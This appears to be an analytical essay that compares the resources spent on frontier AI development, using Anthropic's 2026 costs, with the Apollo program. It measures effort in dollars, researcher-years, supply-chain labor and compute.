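Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, published accounts before they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Zhipu spent about 2.2 billion yuan on research and development in 2024. About 70 percent of that went to computing services, and the share was slightly higher in the first half of 2025. MiniMax also spent more on computing for training than on its research staff. Both companies are far smaller than Anthropic and hire engineers in a cheaper labor market, but Zhipu's share is very close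 to the 68 percent in the middle row. The match is partly a coincidence, because research and development expense includes items besides compute and pay.

### Did the staff share shrink?

An older estimate gave staff a larger share of the cost. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), by Cottier, Rahman, Fattorini and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, estimated the cost of developing a few well-known models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. It counted the depreciation of the chips used for experiments and training, the energy, and the pay of research staff over the months of development. With stock included in pay, staff made up 29 to 49 percent of the total, chips and other hardware 47 to 67 percent, and energy 2 to 6 percent. Without stock, the staff share was 19 to 33 percent.

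Those models each cost tens of millions of dollars in chips and about as much in staff. Anthropic's research now uses billions of dollars of compute in six months, but the staff share is still within the old range, at 32 percent in the middle row of the table above. Including the whole catch-up charge raises it to 49 percent, the top of that range.

Cottier and colleagues costed individual models, while the Anthropic figure covers all of the company's research and counts every employee. On the same basis, Anthropic's staff share would be lower, perhaps about a quarter, since about a third of its pay probably goes to people outside research. That would be a decline from 2024, but a modest one for such a large rise in compute spending, because pay rose as well. Developers compete for a small number of researchers and offer them stock in companies whose value has multiplied, so labor has become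 more expensive as the quantity of chips has grown.

### How far the usual account holds

Most data center spending goes to chips, power and buildings, almost by definition. These also make up a narrow majority of Anthropic's total costs, though that depends on how one treats stock compensation.

| Accounts | Compute share as recorded | Without stock pay | With the $2.9 billion catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|
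| Data center campus, building cost | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Anthropic, all operating costs, first half of 2026 | 53% | 61% | 45% |
| Anthropic, research compute and pay only (estimate) | 68% | 90% | 51% |

Compute is a larger expense than pay even in the rightmost column. Adding the catch-up to the recorded stock pay and the assumed cash pay brings pay to $5.75 billion, or 29 percent of the enlarged total, compared with 45 percent for compute. The remaining quarter goes to resellers, marketing and other expenses.

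So a developer is less compute-intensive than the data centers it rents. The claim also conflates Anthropic's high spending on compute with its very small workforce for its size. At the third-quarter pace, Anthropic's operating costs are about $13 million a year per employee. NASA spent about $13,500 per worker per year in the 1960s, or roughly $160,000 in 2025 dollars. Anthropic's figure is about eighty times higher, but NASA's count included contractors and many of their suppliers, while Anthropic's includes only its own employees. The people who design its chips and build and run its data centers work for other companies, and Anthropic pays their wages indirectly through rent.

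## Dollars as a measure of effort

Dollars at least cover the effort of both Apollo and Anthropic, whereas counting people would miss most of Anthropic's effort and counting chips would miss nearly all of Apollo's.

### The case for dollars

A dollar total adds up inputs that have no other common unit. Apollo's total combined machinists' hours, concrete for the launch pads and antennas for the tracking network. A data center's total combines chips, substations and electricians' time. Each input is weighted by its price. An engineer's hour counts for more than a clerk's because employers pay more for it, and a firm that keeps its costs down has a reason to pay no more than an input is worth to it.

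Dollars also measure what a society gave up, which economists call opportunity cost. In *Explaining the Measures of Worth*, Officer and Williamson give the example of a $20 book, which is worth anything else its buyer could have bought for $20. The engineers who designed the lunar module could have designed airliners, and the crews who build data centers could be building houses. Officer and Williamson credit Adam Smith, who wrote that the real price of a thing is "the toil and trouble of acquiring it".

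Both arguments depend on prices, and the prices in Apollo's accounts are about sixty years older than the ones in AI's.

### Four ways to restate Apollo's cost

Restating an old cost in today's dollars means multiplying it by the growth of an index. If the index stood at 20 in 1965 and stands at 200 now, $1 billion in 1965 becomes $10 billion. The hard part is choosing the index. Dreier (2019), in *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*, gives the example of a loaf of bread that cost 50 cents in 1961 and $3 recently. The price rose sixfold, but the loaf now takes a smaller share of household income (0.006 percent, down from 0.009 percent) because incomes rose even faster.

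The most familiar index is the Consumer Price Index (CPI), which tracks the cost of what an average household buys, such as food, housing and medical care. *Seven Ways to Compute the Relative Value of a U.S. Dollar Amount*, MeasuringWorth's guide to comparing money across time, uses the CPI to convert NASA's 1966 estimate of Apollo's cost from $22.7 billion to $194 billion, an increase by a factor of 8.5. The same multiplier converts the final cost of $25.8 billion to about $220 billion. According to the guide, the CPI suits Apollo badly because households don't buy rockets or launch pads.

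NASA's New Start Index tracks the cost of aerospace projects. Dreier applied it separately to each year's Apollo spending to get the $309 billion that the Planetary Society reports. That is 12 times the amount originally spent, so by this index aerospace costs have risen considerably faster than household prices. The total may also rely partly on a second index, because *Project Apollo 1960*, Dreier's spreadsheet for the previous year's version, adjusts construction spending by an index of factory workers' pay instead.

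A wage index converts a past cost into the amount that would pay for the same labor in a later year. Using the pay and benefits of factory production workers, MeasuringWorth converts its smaller starting figure to $222 billion, 9.8 times the original. The same multiplier gives about $252 billion for the whole program. Roughly 60 percent of Apollo's spending went to wages, so this index suits more of the spending than the CPI does. It is less suited to engineers, whose pay may have grown at a different rate from that of factory workers.

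The last method uses gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, instead of a price index. It multiplies the share of GDP spent on the program by today's GDP. Dreier calculates that Apollo's share would have come to $655 billion in 2020. American GDP was about $21 trillion that year, so Apollo took about 3.1 percent of a single year's output, spread over the life of the program. With GDP now at about $32 trillion, the same share is about $1 trillion.

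The table compares each result with the $800 billion projected for AI in 2026.

| Conversion | Apollo's total cost | One year of AI ÷ all of Apollo | One year of AI ÷ average Apollo year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices | $220 billion | 3.6 | 47 |
| Production workers' pay | $252 billion | 3.2 | 41 |
| NASA's aerospace index | $309 billion | 2.6 | 34 |
| Share of GDP | about $1,000 billion | 0.8 | 10 |

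The first two rows are probably about a tenth too low. MeasuringWorth's multipliers match growth since 1969, so it seems to treat every dollar as if it were spent that year. Most of the spending came earlier, when prices and wages were lower. The choice of year matters a lot. BGR's *How Much Did NASA's Apollo Program Actually Cost The US?* also uses the CPI but gets only $189 billion for the full $25.8 billion, about what treating it all as 1973 money would give. Dreier's year-by-year method avoids this problem.

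The GDP deflator, an index of prices across the whole economy, would widen the range further, because it puts Apollo at about $168 billion. So one year of AI spending is between a little less than the cost of the whole Apollo program and nearly five times as much.

### Why published GDP shares disagree

El Diario's *Se invertirá más en centros de datos que en lo se gastó*, citing figures from the *Wall Street Journal*, puts Apollo at 0.2 percent of GDP and AI infrastructure at about 2.1 percent. Other figures for Apollo's share are two or three times higher. They can all be right, because they differ in whether they cover Apollo alone or all of NASA, and whether they describe an average year or the peak.

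| | Apollo alone | All of NASA |
|---|---|---|
| Average year, 1960–73 | about 0.2% | about 0.4% |
| Peak year | about 0.46% | about 0.7% |

NASA's total for the period was $49.4 billion, nearly twice Apollo's, according to The Planetary Society. Dividing Dreier's yearly costs by GDP shows that Apollo's share peaked in fiscal 1964, two years before its inflation-adjusted spending did, because the economy was growing quickly. The peak share for all of NASA is based on the $5.25 billion that Congress appropriated for fiscal 1965.

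Shares of the federal budget can also be confused with shares of GDP. CBS News' *Apollo 11* reports that NASA accounted for about 4.4 percent of the federal budget in 1966, a much larger share than any in the table because the budget is much smaller than the economy. The same article quotes Dreier explaining the GDP method with the words "if Apollo occupied 2 percent of GDP in 1965". The 2 percent is hypothetical, but readers could easily mistake it for Apollo's actual share that year, which was about 0.43 percent.

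The AI figures vary too. El Diario's 2.1 percent covers up to $670 billion of spending by four firms, while the $800 billion projection for five firms would be 2.5 percent. Van Nieuwerburgh's 3.6 percent is an average for 2025–2032 and covers the whole American buildout, whoever pays for it. His later, lower projection would bring it to about 3.2 percent. Depending on which figures are compared, AI's share is three to sixteen times Apollo's. The fairest comparison for 2026 is probably with Apollo's peak year, which gives a ratio of about five.

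A share of GDP is a good measure of priority but a poor measure of effort. The economy is much larger than it was in 1965, so the same share now pays for far more people and machines. A government that repeated Apollo today with the same workforce and equipment would use a smaller share of GDP than the first time. The share can also be high for a project that involved very little work. El Diario's list includes the Louisiana Purchase, in which the government spent 3 percent of GDP on land.

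NASA's index is the best of the four for comparing effort, and wages are a reasonable check. The ratio of 2.6 is therefore the one to start from, though it still doesn't adjust for AI's own prices.

### Computation gets cheaper, but engineers do not

A fixed sum buys more computation each year. Epoch AI divides the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them. By this measure, performance per dollar grew about 49 percent a year after inflation from 2023 to 2025 (uncertainty range 36 to 66 percent), doubling every 1.7 years. It barely grew until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, a new generation of NVIDIA chips. A list of trends that Epoch AI (2026) updated in November still gives the 49 percent rate.

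If engineers' pay rises with inflation, a fixed sum in constant dollars buys the same number of their hours every year. If pay rises faster, as it has for AI researchers, the sum buys fewer hours each year.

Suppose a laboratory spends $200 million a year, after inflation, for five years. Half buys chips, and the other half pays 200 engineers $500,000 each.

| Year | Spending | Engineers | Computing power of that year's chips (year 1 = 1) |
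|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 million | 200 | 1.0 |
| 2 | $200 million | 200 | 1.5 |
| 3 | $200 million | 200 | 2.2 |
| 4 | $200 million | 200 | 3.3 |
| 5 | $200 million | 200 | 4.9 |

In constant dollars, the laboratory's effort hasn't changed. But it now buys almost five times as much computing power for the same staff.

One could try to correct for this by valuing both years at the same prices, but the answer depends on which year's prices one uses. At year 1 prices, the chips bought in year 5 would have cost about $493 million, so the year 5 budget is worth $593 million and effort has nearly tripled. At year 5 prices, the chips bought in year 1 would have cost only about $20 million, so the year 1 budget is worth $120 million and effort has grown by about two thirds. Both answers are valid, and an index can't give a single figure for growth when one price falls a long way relative to another.

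This problem hardly affects Apollo, since computing was only a small part of its cost. Constant dollars therefore describe the growth of Apollo's effort fairly well but hide much of the growth in AI's. The distortion is severe over longer periods. In 2025 dollars, NVIDIA's GB300 chip costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but has roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. A running total such as TechRadar's $1.6 trillion of AI investment since 2013 adds early and late dollars together as if they had bought the same amount of computing.

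The 49 percent figure is based on the peak speeds in chip makers' specifications, and Epoch AI warns that real performance can differ substantially. It also covers only chips, and buildings, power and other equipment are not getting cheaper nearly as fast, so computation per dollar of total spending probably grows more slowly.

### How much of a chip's price is profit

NVIDIA, which has received most of the money spent on AI chips in recent years, can charge far more for them than they cost to make. It reported a gross margin of 74.8 percent for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, so about 25 cents of each dollar spent on its chips paid for the direct cost of making them and about 75 cents was gross profit. The margin covers all of NVIDIA's products, but data centers bring in 93 percent of its revenue.

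Some of the gross profit pays for work too. The income statement for the previous quarter, which NVIDIA (2026) published in August, shows how much:

| Use of one dollar of NVIDIA's revenue | Cents |
|---|---|
| Production | 25.0 |
| Research and development | 7.3 |
| Sales and administration | 1.4 |
| Operating profit | 66.2 |

Part of the margin does pay for effort, namely research on the next generation of chips, which is a large part of why computation keeps getting cheaper. But this research takes only about a tenth of the gross profit. The 7 cents is arguably too low, because today's profit also rewards work that engineers did years ago, when the company's sales were far smaller. Still, it is hard to see most of the 66 cents as payment for anyone's work. In the October quarter, NVIDIA returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders, about three times its operating expenses.

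Apollo's main contracts left much less room for profit. Under a cost-plus contract, NASA repaid the contractor's allowable costs and added a fee. Federal law capped a fixed fee for research and development at 15 percent of the estimated cost, so if the work cost what was estimated, the fee could be at most 13 cents of each dollar NASA paid. Actual profits were probably lower, because large aerospace companies earned about 6 percent of sales before tax in 1965. At that rate, 94 cents of an Apollo dollar covered costs, compared with 34 cents of a dollar spent at NVIDIA.

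Contractors on cost-plus contracts get their costs back and so have little reason to keep them down. Some of Apollo's spending may therefore have gone to work that a thriftier program would have avoided.

Removing profit narrows the gap between the projects. If two thirds of the $4.7 billion spent on chip racks for Van Nieuwerburgh's campus is operating profit, the campus used about $5.1 billion of resources, or 62 percent of its price. The same share of all $800 billion of AI spending is about $500 billion. Taking 6 percent off Apollo's cost leaves about $290 billion, so the ratio of AI to Apollo falls from 2.6 to 1.7. This correction is probably too large, because the racks contain other companies' parts, and Google and Amazon design some of their own chips and pay closer to cost for them.

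Spending is also a poor measure of computing power when some companies get chips near cost. According to Epoch AI's figures, at the end of 2025 a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e chip bought about 2.5 times as much performance as a dollar spent on NVIDIA's GB300. Part of the gap exists because Google pays its manufacturing partners directly, without NVIDIA's margin. Two companies could therefore own the same amount of computing power and report very different spending on it.

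Nvidia's margin also changes. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that the company expects a margin of 71 to 72 percent in the next quarter. At 71.5 percent, each dollar customers spent would pay for 28.5 cents of production instead of 25.2, or 13 percent more, even if their total spending stayed the same.

### How dollars do on the three tests

Dollars easily pass the coverage test because NASA and the AI companies all kept their accounts in dollars. Converting them still requires judgment, and the four methods in the first table give results that differ by a factor of more than four.

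Dollars do less well on the input test. Money spent on work and materials is an input, but a seller's profit is not, and that profit can grow because AI is succeeding. Better models attract customers, developers then compete for scarce chips, and sellers can charge more. The premium Anthropic paid for short-term computing capacity in the third quarter of 2026 is a small example. When this happens, spending rises without a matching rise in computation, and some of the progress gets counted as effort. Stock pay has a similar problem, because new grants to researchers tend to be worth more when their company's valuation rises.

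Limited evidence mildly supports using spending to predict results. Dreier compared NASA's spending on Apollo's vehicles and their modern counterparts at the same stage of development, in 2019 dollars. NASA had spent $60 billion on the Saturn V and $17.5 billion on the Space Launch System, its current heavy rocket. It had spent $39 billion on Apollo's command and service module and $16.6 billion on the Orion crew capsule. Apollo met its deadline, while the Space Launch System had not yet flown when Dreier wrote. Money may not be the whole explanation, because the modern programs also went through extensive modifications as successive administrations changed their goals, according to CBS News.

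For AI, dollars are a poor predictor over more than a year or two unless they are corrected for chip prices. They are more useful for judging how long spending can keep growing. AI spending is 2.5 percent of GDP, so it can't grow tenfold without taking a quarter of the economy. Computation could still grow tenfold in about six years on a flat budget if computation per dollar of chip spending keeps rising 49 percent a year.

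## Researcher-years and other counts of labor

A count of people's working time doesn't include anyone's profit and needs no price index, because a researcher-year means the same in 1965 as in 2026. Deciding whom to count is difficult, though, and for AI the choice can change the total by a factor of a hundred or more.

### Who counts as a researcher

Statistical offices around the world follow the *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), a handbook from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Its main unit of labor is the full-time equivalent (FTE), which is the hours a person actually spent on research and development in a year divided by the hours people conventionally work in a year. An engineer who joins a laboratory in July and spends 80 percent of her time on research adds 0.4 FTE that year. Nobody can add more than 1, so a full-time researcher who works 80-hour weeks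 counts the same as a colleague who works standard hours. A headcount records each of these people as one person, so headcounts of research staff are usually higher than FTE counts.

The OECD sorts research personnel by what they do, regardless of their job title or degree. The examples in the table are illustrations:

| Category | Tasks | Example from Apollo | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
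| Researchers | Creating new knowledge, or managing that work | An engineer designing a new engine | A scientist devising a new training method |
| Technicians | Technical tasks, normally under researchers' supervision | A technician running an engine test | A programmer writing code for someone else's experiment |
| Other supporting staff | Craft, clerical or administrative work directly for the project | A machinist building a test model | An administrator attached to one research team |
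| Outside the count | Indirect services | Security guards and canteen staff | Staff of a central computer department |

The last row matters a great deal for AI because the cost of indirect services counts as research spending, but the people who provide them do not count as research personnel. The same goes for workers from an outside firm if the laboratory has no say in choosing them. A machinist who built a test version of the lunar module therefore counts toward Apollo's research labor, while a technician who keeps a rented data center running does not count toward an AI developer's. These rules alone make Apollo look more labor-intensive than AI.

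Neither NASA's records nor the AI companies' accounts use the OECD's categories. NASA's closest category to the OECD's "researchers" is "scientists and engineers", which probably includes some people the OECD would call technicians. The researcher-years below use that looser definition for both projects.

### Dividing the budget by a wage

Often the only figure available is a research budget. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) converts budgets into numbers of researchers by dividing research spending by the average income of American men with at least four years of college. The paper calls the result the "effective" number of researchers, meaning the number the money could have hired.

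Their best-known example is Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. To estimate the number of effective researchers, they added up the research budgets of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, adjusted for how much of each firm's research concerned chips, and divided by the wage. Effective researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while chip density kept growing at the same rate, so each researcher's contribution to that growth fell by a factor of 18. That factor varies with whose budgets they include, from 8 on their narrowest count of the whole industry to 26 on their broadest, and is 347 for Intel alone.

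Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the wage to get a number of effective researchers, even though some of that spending pays for equipment. If a country with a fixed population always spends 3 percent of its output on research, and its output and wages double, its research spending doubles too. The number of effective researchers therefore stays the same. This is the right answer to their question, because the country is still giving up the same share of its people's work.

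The method goes wrong when most of the budget buys chips. Anthropic spent an estimated $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* gives Anthropic's personnel costs as $4.8 billion for the first nine months and $1.7 billion for the third quarter. That leaves $3.1 billion for the first half, slightly more than the $2.85 billion estimated earlier from an assumed salary. Anthropic had about 3,300 employees on average, so each cost about $1.87 million a year, roughly 70 percent of it in stock.

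If two thirds of the staff worked on research, they would have supplied 1,100 researcher-years in those six months at a cost of $2.06 billion, and the research budget would come to $8 billion. The table shows that budget divided first by $125,000, a rough figure for an American graduate's yearly income, and then by Anthropic's own cost per employee.

| Method | Researcher-years from pay | Researcher-years from computing | Total |
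|---|---|---|---|
| Counting people | 1,100 | 0 | 1,100 |
| Dividing by a graduate's income | 16,500 | 47,400 | 63,900 |
| Dividing by Anthropic's cost per employee | 1,100 | 3,200 | 4,300 |

Dividing spending by a graduate's income converts the computing bill into 47,400 researcher-years of work that nobody did. It also counts each employee as fifteen researchers, because each costs as much as fifteen graduates. Dividing by Anthropic's own cost per employee still adds almost three nonexistent researchers for every real one.

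The number of effective researchers doesn't measure the labor that went into the chips either, because so much of a chip's price is the seller's profit. It also doesn't track computing power. If a laboratory spent the same amount on chips every year, its number of effective researchers would stay constant while the computing power it bought rose by about half each year.

The method also distorts the comparison with Apollo. Dividing NASA's fiscal 1965 appropriation of $5.25 billion by a graduate's income at the time, perhaps $10,000, gives 525,000 effective researchers. That is about six times the 86,100 scientists and engineers that NASA and its contractors actually had. For Anthropic, the method gives 58 times the actual number.

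Counting labor measures effort much better where pay is the main cost. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) calculate in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* that payroll is about 80 percent of the value added by American research and development organizations. At Anthropic, pay is about 26 percent of the research budget.

### The leading developers and the wider field

The narrowest count of labor toward AGI covers research staff at the leading developers. Anthropic's workforce grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 at the end of September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. If it grew at a constant percentage rate, Anthropic's employees worked about 4,400 person-years over those 21 months. If two thirds of them were researchers, that is about 2,900 researcher-years. Scientists and engineers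 at NASA and its contractors worked as many person-years in twelve days of 1965.

Anthropic is one of several such companies, and none of the others has published a comparable filing. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses yearly headcounts for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from PitchBook, a business database. The figures don't separate research and engineering staff from operations and product staff, so Whitfill and Wu assume that the ratio between the two groups stayed constant. This assumption is enough for studying growth, but not for finding the number of researchers.

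Two thirds of Anthropic's 5,300 employees is about 3,500. If the leading developers together have six to ten times that many research staff, the total is roughly 21,000 to 35,000. The multiple is a guess, since some rivals are larger than Anthropic and others much smaller.

The middle count covers everyone who does AI research, including university staff and people at smaller companies. FTEs matter most for this count because few academics do research all year. For example, a department might have ten professors who each spend 30 percent of their time on AI research and forty doctoral students whom the university pays to do it full time. It would have fifty people but 43 FTEs. If the university paid only half of the students, the OECD's conventions would generally exclude the other twenty, and the department would have 23 FTEs.

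No official statistics seem to count AI researchers in this way. Douglas and Verstyuk use the number of people in computer-related occupations, which includes many programmers who have never worked on AI. That number suits a study of trends over several decades, but it doesn't measure the size of the field.

Apollo received about 58 percent of NASA's money in 1965, so if scientists and engineers were distributed in the same proportion, about 50,000 of them worked on it. The leading AI developers have 21,000 to 35,000 researchers, so the field would match Apollo if it had another 15,000 to 29,000 elsewhere. Universities and other companies almost certainly have that many, but most of those researchers are not trying to build AGI, and it is hard to say how much their work contributes to it.

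### Builders, chip workers and annotators

The broadest count also includes the people who make what the researchers use. The cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's 200-megawatt campus includes $2.6 billion for buildings and power. If half of that goes to wages, and a year of labor costs $100,000, building the campus takes 13,000 person-years, excluding its computing equipment. The 200 permanent staff assumed earlier would take 65 years to do that much work.

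Data annotators are harder to count. They write example answers, label images, or judge which of two responses is better, and developers use the results to train models. Many probably work part-time, so their headcount is much higher than their number of FTEs. Twenty thousand people who each work ten hours a week are 5,000 FTEs.

According to its accounts, Anthropic spent at most about $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026 on everything other than compute, personnel and partners' fees, including data, offices and lawyers. If a quarter of this went to annotation at $60,000 per person-year, it paid for about 9,000 person-years of work in six months. This is speculative, but it would be several times the working time of Anthropic's own employees. Annotators may well be the largest group of people whose work goes directly into the models, and the OECD's rules would exclude most of them if they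 work through outside firms.

### Tracing labor through purchases

Chip workers are further from the developer, and many work for suppliers of suppliers. Economists trace this "embodied" labor with input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other industry per dollar of output. Each purchase leads to further purchases, and each round adds workers to the count.

A simplified economy has two industries. For every dollar of output, the equipment industry buys 20 cents of equipment and 30 cents of supplies, and it uses 2 person-years of labor per $1 million of output. The supplies industry buys 10 cents of equipment and 40 cents of supplies per dollar of output, and it uses 5 person-years per $1 million. Someone orders $100 million of servers.

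| Round | Equipment output | Supplies output | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order itself | $100 million | $0 | 200 |
| Suppliers | $20 million | $30 million | 190 |
| Suppliers' suppliers | $7 million | $18 million | 104 |
| The next round | $3.2 million | $9.3 million | 53 |
| All later rounds | $3.1 million | $9.4 million | 53 |
| Total | $133.3 million | $66.7 million | 600 |

The server maker's payroll accounts for 200 of the 600 person-years the order took. Economists can add up all the rounds of purchases at once. If *A* is the table of purchases per dollar of output, *y* the order and *x* the total output, then *x* = *Ax* + *y*, so *x* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*y*, where *I* is the identity matrix. Multiplying each industry's part of *x* by its labor per dollar of output and adding the results gives the embodied labor.

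The method has weaknesses that matter for AI. It uses each industry's average labor per dollar, so it would count as much labor per dollar for an expensive AI chip as for an ordinary component. It needs tables for several countries, because much of the manufacturing happens abroad. The tables also treat a new chip factory as an investment instead of a supply, so they leave out the labor of building it unless someone adds it separately.

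A cruder calculation gives an order-of-magnitude estimate of 2.5 million person-years. The five big cloud and internet firms are projected to spend $800 billion in 2026, or about $500 billion without the chip sellers' profits. The estimate assumes that half of that becomes wages somewhere along the supply chain and that a person-year costs $100,000, roughly the average aerospace pay of 1965 converted with NASA's index. Wage shares of 40 to 60 percent and labor costs of $80,000 to $150,000 give a range of 1.3 to 3.8 million.

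### Apollo at the same widths

Apollo provides a check on this calculation. Excluding profits, the program cost about $290 billion in 2025 dollars, which converts to 1.45 million person-years by the same method. The estimate based on NASA's employment records, which already include many suppliers, is 1.55 million.

Scientists and engineers on all NASA programs supplied about 525,000 researcher-years from 1960 to 1968. Apollo's share was roughly 315,000, and the years to 1971 bring it to about 365,000. Dividing each count by the money it goes with shows how labor-intensive the two projects are:

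| Width | Apollo | AI | Apollo, years per $1 million | AI, years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers on the project | 365,000 researcher-years, whole program | 1,100 researcher-years, Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 1.2 | 0.14 |
| The wider field | 86,100 scientists and engineers, all NASA programs, 1965 | No reliable count | n/a | n/a |
| Everyone, suppliers included | 1.55 million person-years, whole program | about 2.5 million person-years, five firms, 2026 | 5.0 | 3.1 |

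A dollar spent on Apollo bought almost nine times as much research labor as a dollar of Anthropic's research budget. When suppliers are included, the ratio falls to 1.6.

The ratio of 1.6 is partly an assumption, because the calculation gives AI much the same wage share as Apollo after excluding profits. Chip factories rely heavily on expensive machinery, so AI's true wage share may be lower. If it were 40 percent, the ratio would be 2. Cheaper labor in the countries that supply much of the equipment would lower the ratio. It is hard to get the ratio back to anywhere near nine.

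By the widest count, AI uses far more labor than Apollo did in absolute terms. One year of AI construction probably takes more labor than the whole Apollo program. But much of that labor serves ordinary customers, and very little of it is research.

### The case for counting people

The main argument for researcher-years is that new ideas come from people. Bloom and colleagues start from an equation common to many models of economic growth, in which growth equals the number of researchers times their productivity. Douglas and Verstyuk argue similarly for AI that computers, like other capital, produce nothing until someone uses them.

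Douglas and Verstyuk also try to estimate how much labor contributes to research output. They give labor a weight of 0.8 and computing 0.2, because payroll accounts for 80 percent of value added in research organizations. Doubling the staff would then raise output by 74 percent, while doubling the computing would raise it by only 15 percent. Their model fits the record of AI papers and patents reasonably well. Computing resources double about every two years, so at a weight of 0.2 output should double every ten years, which is roughly what happened.

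This is weaker support for researcher-years than it seems. A large weight on labor doesn't make labor a good predictor if the number of people hardly changes, and nearly all the growth in this model comes from computing. The weight is also based on research organizations in general. At Anthropic, pay is about a quarter of the research budget, so the same reasoning would give labor a weight of about 0.26, and doubling the staff would raise output by only 20 percent.

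The second argument for researcher-years is that they can be counted in any era, including those before computers. This makes them the easiest of the three measures to apply to both Apollo and AI, and it is why Davidson could use them in a forecast that draws on the history of other research fields.

His unit of effort, a 1 percent rise in cumulative researcher-years, also helps explain why 18 times as many researchers did not speed up Moore's Law. If research effort grows about 7 percent a year for long enough, cumulative researcher-years also grow about 7 percent a year. Each year then adds about seven of these units, however many people that takes, so progress should be steady. Forecasting from the number of researchers in each year would have wrongly implied an 18-fold speedup.

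### Skill, crowding and tools

A simple headcount gives every researcher equal weight. Bloom and colleagues argue that dividing spending by a wage already adjusts for skill, because less talented researchers earn less and so count for less. This is reasonable for a large industry with ordinary pay. At Anthropic, it would count each employee as fifteen graduates, and much of that weight reflects the company's rising valuation. Cash pay is a better guide. Without stock, Anthropic's staff cost about $540,000 each per year, which would count each as about four graduates. Even that figure partly reflects how few people have the right experience.

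Douglas and Verstyuk use no weights. Pay in the occupations they study has exceeded average pay by a constant margin since 1970, which they take as support for assuming that average skill also stayed roughly constant. This argument is reasonable for a whole profession over fifty years, but it is much weaker for a few thousand people whom AI developers have competed fiercely to hire.

Crowding is a more serious problem, because when more people work at once, some of them duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. Economists describe this parallelization penalty with an exponent, usually written λ (lambda), and take the useful effort of *S* researchers to be *S* to the power λ. There is no penalty when λ = 1, while at λ = 0.75, a value Bloom and colleagues use as a robustness check, doubling the researchers raises useful effort by 68 percent. Whitfill and Wu apply an exponent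 of at most 1 to people and research computing combined, since running twice as many experiments at once can cause the same waste.

Because of the penalty, equal totals of researcher-years can represent unequal effort. A hundred people working for ten years and a thousand people working for one year both supply 1,000 researcher-years, but with λ = 0.75 the smaller team achieves 78 percent more. The penalty reduces the totals for both Apollo and AI, since both are crash programs. The number of scientists and engineers on NASA's programs grew 8.5-fold between 1960 and 1966, but at the same λ their useful effort grew only fivefold. Anthropic's staff grew 5.6-fold from the end of 2024 to September 2026, and their useful effort grew 3.7-fold.

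Bloom and colleagues give several reasons for leaving the penalty out:

- Wages already account for the declining talent of later recruits.
- A penalty would change the size of the fall in research productivity but not the fact that it fell.
- It should matter less when research grows slowly than when a laboratory doubles in a year.
- Economists don't agree on the value of λ, and one suggested that it could even exceed 1 because researchers learn from each other.

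The second reason is enough for them, since they only need to know whether productivity is falling, but it doesn't help a forecaster, who needs the size of the effect. The third is a reason not to ignore the penalty for AI, because Anthropic's headcount grew by about 170 percent in a single year.

The last objection to counting labor is that it leaves out tools. In mid-1968, the land, buildings and equipment NASA had built up over many years came to about $68,000 for each scientist and engineer on its programs, or roughly $800,000 in today's money. Anthropic spent about $5.4 million on computing per researcher-year in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware puts the same kind of computing at $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025, so spending rose almost fivefold in a year while the average workforce grew about 2.7-fold. A count of staff alone would have left out nearly half of that growth.

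A defender of researcher-years can reply that better tools make each researcher more productive, and that a measure of effort should leave productivity out. This works if tools improve at a steady pace, because a forecaster can then extrapolate productivity along with the number of people. It also works for tools that come from outside the field, such as better materials from another industry.

A count of researchers is a poor measure of effort for AI developers, who choose each year how much of their budget to spend on computing and how much on staff. A developer that stopped hiring and doubled its computing would show no increase in effort. The measure fails completely once tools do the researchers' own work. In the third quarter of 2026, according to Mint, the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, and in September Claude wrote 90 percent of the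 contributions to the company's code. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, so this doesn't mean that each engineer now does 45 times as much work. But a count of people would be the same if Claude had written none of the code.

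## Compute and effective compute

A count of researchers leaves out compute, the number of operations (FLOP) that a developer's chips perform. Multiplying the number of chips by the speed they reach and the time they run gives this total. A thousand chips that could each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, but reach 40 percent of that speed in practice, carry out about 10²⁴ FLOP in a month.

The other component of effective compute is algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If reaching a certain score took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP last year and takes 10²⁴ now, *A* has tripled.

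Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by *A*. If a developer's compute grows fivefold every year and its efficiency threefold, its effective compute grows fifteenfold:

| Year | Physical compute (FLOP) | *A* (year 1 = 1) | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10²⁴ | 1 | 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 5 × 10²⁴ | 3 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 9 | 2.25 × 10²⁶ |

The last figure means that a developer still using year 1 methods would have needed 2.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP to match the year 3 model. Effective compute is therefore relative to a base year.

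Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, so the fivefold growth is at the top of that range. The threefold growth in efficiency is much less certain. If efficiency grew tenfold a year instead, effective compute in year 3 would be eleven times higher.

### Measuring efficiency at a fixed score

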